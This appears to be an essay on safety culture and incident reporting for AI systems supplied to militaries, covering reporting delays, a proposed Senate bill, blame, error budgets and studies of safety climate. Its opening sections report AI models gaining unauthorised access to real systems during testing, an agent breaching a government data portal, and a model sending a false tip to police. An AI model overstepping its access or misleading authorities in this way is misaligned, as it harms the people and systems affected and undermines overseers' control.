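A supplier often learns about a dangerous behaviour before its customers do, because it runs far more tests and serves far more users. The customers may not hear about it in time.

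Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was connected to the internet. A supplier and a military test range could easily make the same mistake, each assuming that the other had cut the connection.

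In other cases the people affected learned of the incident very late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were angry that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

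Both companies have published accounts of their agents' misbehaviour, which is more than many suppliers would do, and neither incident seems to have done much damage. The delays in reporting would still be serious for a military, because if models change every 30 days, a force could approve a model, use it in combat and replace it before hearing that it had misbehaved elsewhere.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward in October. Companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, and seven days to report a serious weakness in a model or worrying behaviour by it. They would also have to disclose past cases in which models evaded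 safeguards or acted without prompting, and to certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

These limits would be clearly better than three months, but they have gaps. The seven days begin when the company discovers that an issue is "material", so a company that took ten weeks to reach that view could report on day 75 and still be on time. Three new models could arrive between one 90-day certificate and the next. A small firm with a $20 million contract for software that recognises vehicles from drones would be exempt, although its system's errors could kill more directly than a chatbot's. The bill's full name is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, and it is mainly about spies and thieves. An update that starts to mislabel ambulances might count as a material weakness, but only if somebody at the company judges it to be one.

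A programme manager can set reporting rules in the contract without waiting for Congress. The deadline for reporting could run from when anyone at the supplier first sees behaviour that could cause harm, whether or not the company has confirmed it. This would produce some false alarms, which would take a few hours each. The contract could also require notice before any change to the model.

Information also has to flow from the force to the supplier, which can't fix a fault that only a classified unit has seen. The force needs somebody who can remove the secret details from a crew's report and pass on the rest within days. The supplier needs staff with clearances for cases where the fault can't be understood without those details.

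### Why blame is so convenient

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a person with a bicycle, whom its automated system had failed to recognise. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

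By contrast, Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry found that the loss of the aircraft had nothing to do with the flight crew, according to *Nimrod Review*, an encyclopedia entry on the case. He still blamed individuals and organisations by name, judging them by what their jobs had required of them over several years. An inquiry can therefore hold people responsible without starting with whoever was nearest to the accident.

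Monthly updates make it easier to blame operators unfairly. If an update begins to mislabel ambulances while an operator is still checking tractors, an investigator may see only that nobody checked the ambulance. The investigator should also ask which version was running and when the crew heard what had changed. The investigator can also show ten other trained operators the same pictures, at the same speed and with the same briefing. If seven of them make the same mistake, replacing the operator won't help much.

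### Permission to stop, agreed beforehand

Encouraging people to speak up is not enough. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that cold weather made the launch more dangerous. They were free to object, but the launch still went ahead. Kroll and colleagues argue that an objection will prevail only if the organisation has decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss when somebody objects.

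Large internet companies have a working example, called an error budget. Managers decide in advance how much downtime a service may have. If the service uses up that budget, engineers must make it more reliable before releasing new features. Managers can overrule this, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

A force could set an error budget for the labeller of, say, 20 confirmed dangerous labels a month. When the count reached 20, routine updates would stop, and engineers would install only repairs while they worked on the faults. But a limit on reported errors gives people a reason not to report them, so the consequences should fall on the programme and its supplier, never on the unit that sent the reports. Setting a budget also means accepting that some failures will happen, which is harder to defend for a weapon than for a website.

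The unit also needs authority to act in emergencies. A duty officer might have standing orders to restore the previous model if two crews report the same dangerous error on the same day. Nobody should punish the officer if the alarm is false. The orders should include an option to run the system in a reduced mode, because switching everything off during an attack could be worse than continuing to use the faulty system.

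### Does safety culture change accident rates?

The evidence is weaker than safety campaigns suggest. Most of it comes from surveys of "safety climate", meaning what people in a unit think about safety there.

*An Assessment of the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Mishap Risk* (O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues, 2011) is one of the most careful studies of this relationship, and covers US naval aviation. It used surveys that crews had completed before any accident, so the accident could not have influenced their answers. The study divided each squadron's history into periods of up to nine months and looked at which ones ended in a serious accident, meaning one that caused at least $200,000 of damage, a death or a permanent disability, or put three people in hospital. Of the 531 periods in the main analysis, 70 ended in such an accident.

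Only three of the 12 survey statements they examined helped to predict accidents:

| Statement | Accident rate where fewer crew agreed (lowest three-quarters) | Accident rate where most agreed (top quarter) |
|---|---|---|
| The command closely monitors whether aircrew are qualified to fly | 14.1% | 10.4% |
| Safety is an integral part of all flight operations | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Aviators who persistently break the rules will jeopardise their careers | 10.1% | 22.6% |

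The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The difference in the last row is much more striking, and it is the opposite of what most commanders would expect. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that the squadrons with more accidents had a culture of blame, which discourages people from admitting mistakes.

That may be right, but the statement is about people who persistently break rules, and a just culture in Reason's sense would discipline them too. Another possible explanation is that squadrons with more dangerous missions have both stricter commanders and more accidents. The researchers allowed for the type of aircraft, but had no data on flying hours, missions or carrier landings. They concluded overall that safety climate and accidents are "at best, weakly related".

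Poor survey answers may be part of the reason. *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys* found substantial bias in 110,014 responses from naval aircrew, many of whom gave the same answer to almost every question. O'Connor and colleagues judged effort by how long each person took, which the Navy had recorded only since 2006, and kept only 23,442 responses.

Accidents can also change survey scores, so a high score may be a sign of a recent accident. Desai, Roberts and Ciavarelli (2006), in *Relationship between safety climate and recent accidents*, found that scores in Navy squadrons tended to be higher after minor and moderate accidents, perhaps because leaders then spent more on safety.

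*The association between safety climate and noncombat injury events* (Socias-Morales, Haas and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger link between safety climate and injuries in the US Air Force. It compared surveys and injury records from 1,547 squadrons between 2014 and 2018. Squadrons had 60% fewer injuries for each extra point on a five-point scale for leadership and communication, and 63% fewer for each extra point for the handling of errors. Injuries are far more common than aircraft accidents, at nearly 16 per squadron over the period, so patterns are easier to see.

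These percentages probably overstate what better leadership would achieve. The researchers adjusted for the size of each squadron but not for its work, and mechanics have more ways to get hurt than office staff. Commanders also chose whether to hold the survey. Because the researchers added up five years of answers and injuries, the study can't show which came first.

A chart from Futron Aviation (2019) shows a similar pattern. Squadrons in the lowest-scoring quarter had 117 accidents within two years of a survey, compared with 51 in the highest-scoring quarter. These totals are not adjusted for how much each squadron flew, and the company sells such assessments.

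The best predictions so far don't use culture at all. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Air Force Safety Tool Forecasts Mishap Risk* describes a machine-learning model that grades more than 2,400 squadrons each month. It puts about a quarter of them in the high-risk group. Over 12 years of data, that quarter had 82% of the worst accidents, and the low-risk squadrons, more than half of the total, had none. Per squadron, the high-risk group had about 14 times as many as all the others:

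(82 ÷ 25) ÷ (18 ÷ 75) ≈ 14

If the Air Force calculated these shares from the same years of data used to train the model, they will overstate how well it forecasts accidents. The model uses factors from accident and personnel records, such as staff shortages, the season and the time since the last accident. It shows where accidents are likely, but not whether a squadron's habits are to blame. It also learns from new data every month, so a change in the model may change a squadron's grade.

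One finding relevant to safety culture is that risk is higher under a new commander, falls as the commander settles in, and can rise again if the commander stays long enough to get too comfortable. *Was this preventable?* (Geracitano, 2025) notes that military vehicle and aircraft accidents are more frequent around the summer months, and links this to the many leaders who change jobs then.

A survey is therefore a poor forecast, but a commander who reads it can still learn what to fix. In Navy Times' *Naval aviation trying to fix flawed safety culture*, the head of the Naval Safety Center complained that some commanding officers had put the surveys away without fixing the problems.

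### "Culture is not an operating system"

Kroll and colleagues warn that safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, its incentives and who holds power in it, and that no set of practices will reliably produce it. They give the example of the official critic, whom companies often appoint to argue against a plan. Experiments have found that this has little effect when colleagues know the disagreement is staged.

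The warning is fair, and the Nimrod case supports it, since the ministry had installed a safety case and even an independent adviser. But most of the practices on the list are rules about authority, records and contracts. Whatever anyone believes about safety, a force can put an end date on an approval, add a button to a screen and give a duty officer the power to withdraw an update. It can't order the officer to use that power, and officers will judge whether they can risk using it by what happens to the first one who withdraws an update and turns out to be wrong.

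Written rules also stay in place when commanders leave. Socias-Morales and colleagues note that Air Force personnel generally change jobs every two or three years. If the habit of reporting odd outputs depends on one enthusiastic colonel, it may end when that colonel moves on, but a contract clause will remain.

### Does caution lose wars?

Defence officials argue that AI must speed up decisions because opponents are speeding up theirs. Caspers quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who told Congress in 2018 that the Pentagon had "an innovation adoption problem". On this view, every approval and end date makes soldiers more likely to go without useful tools.

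Accidents also weaken a force's ability to fight. Seapower's *Rising Accident Rates Taking Toll on Navy, Marine Aircraft Availability* reports that accidents left the Navy and Marine Corps with fewer aircraft to fly. Socias-Morales and colleagues cite a study in which non-combat injuries caused more than 30% of medical evacuations among deployed US soldiers. People also make little use of equipment they distrust. Sullivan told Congress that sailors could concentrate fully on their mission only if they had confidence in the submarine.

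Some of the safety practices also help a force improve its systems faster. A unit that can quickly spot and withdraw a bad update can take the risk of installing new ones sooner, and the supplier can use fault reports to learn what to improve.

Other practices do put a force at a disadvantage. After the Thresher sank, the Navy restricted how deep all its submarines could dive until it understood the loss better. It accepted this disadvantage in the middle of the Cold War, with Soviet submarines at sea. A force under attack may not be able to do the same. If its current labeller can't recognise the enemy's new tank, waiting for full evidence on the next version may kill more people than a hidden fault in that version would. The Pentagon at least writes down the danger of waiting in its "risk of inaction" records for counter-drone equipment.

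A commander in that position can still formally accept the risk. The order might allow an untested version for one mission and 48 hours, list what nobody has tested, and require crews to report every label that looks wrong. After 48 hours the commander has to decide again, and by then the crews will have seen how the model performs in use.
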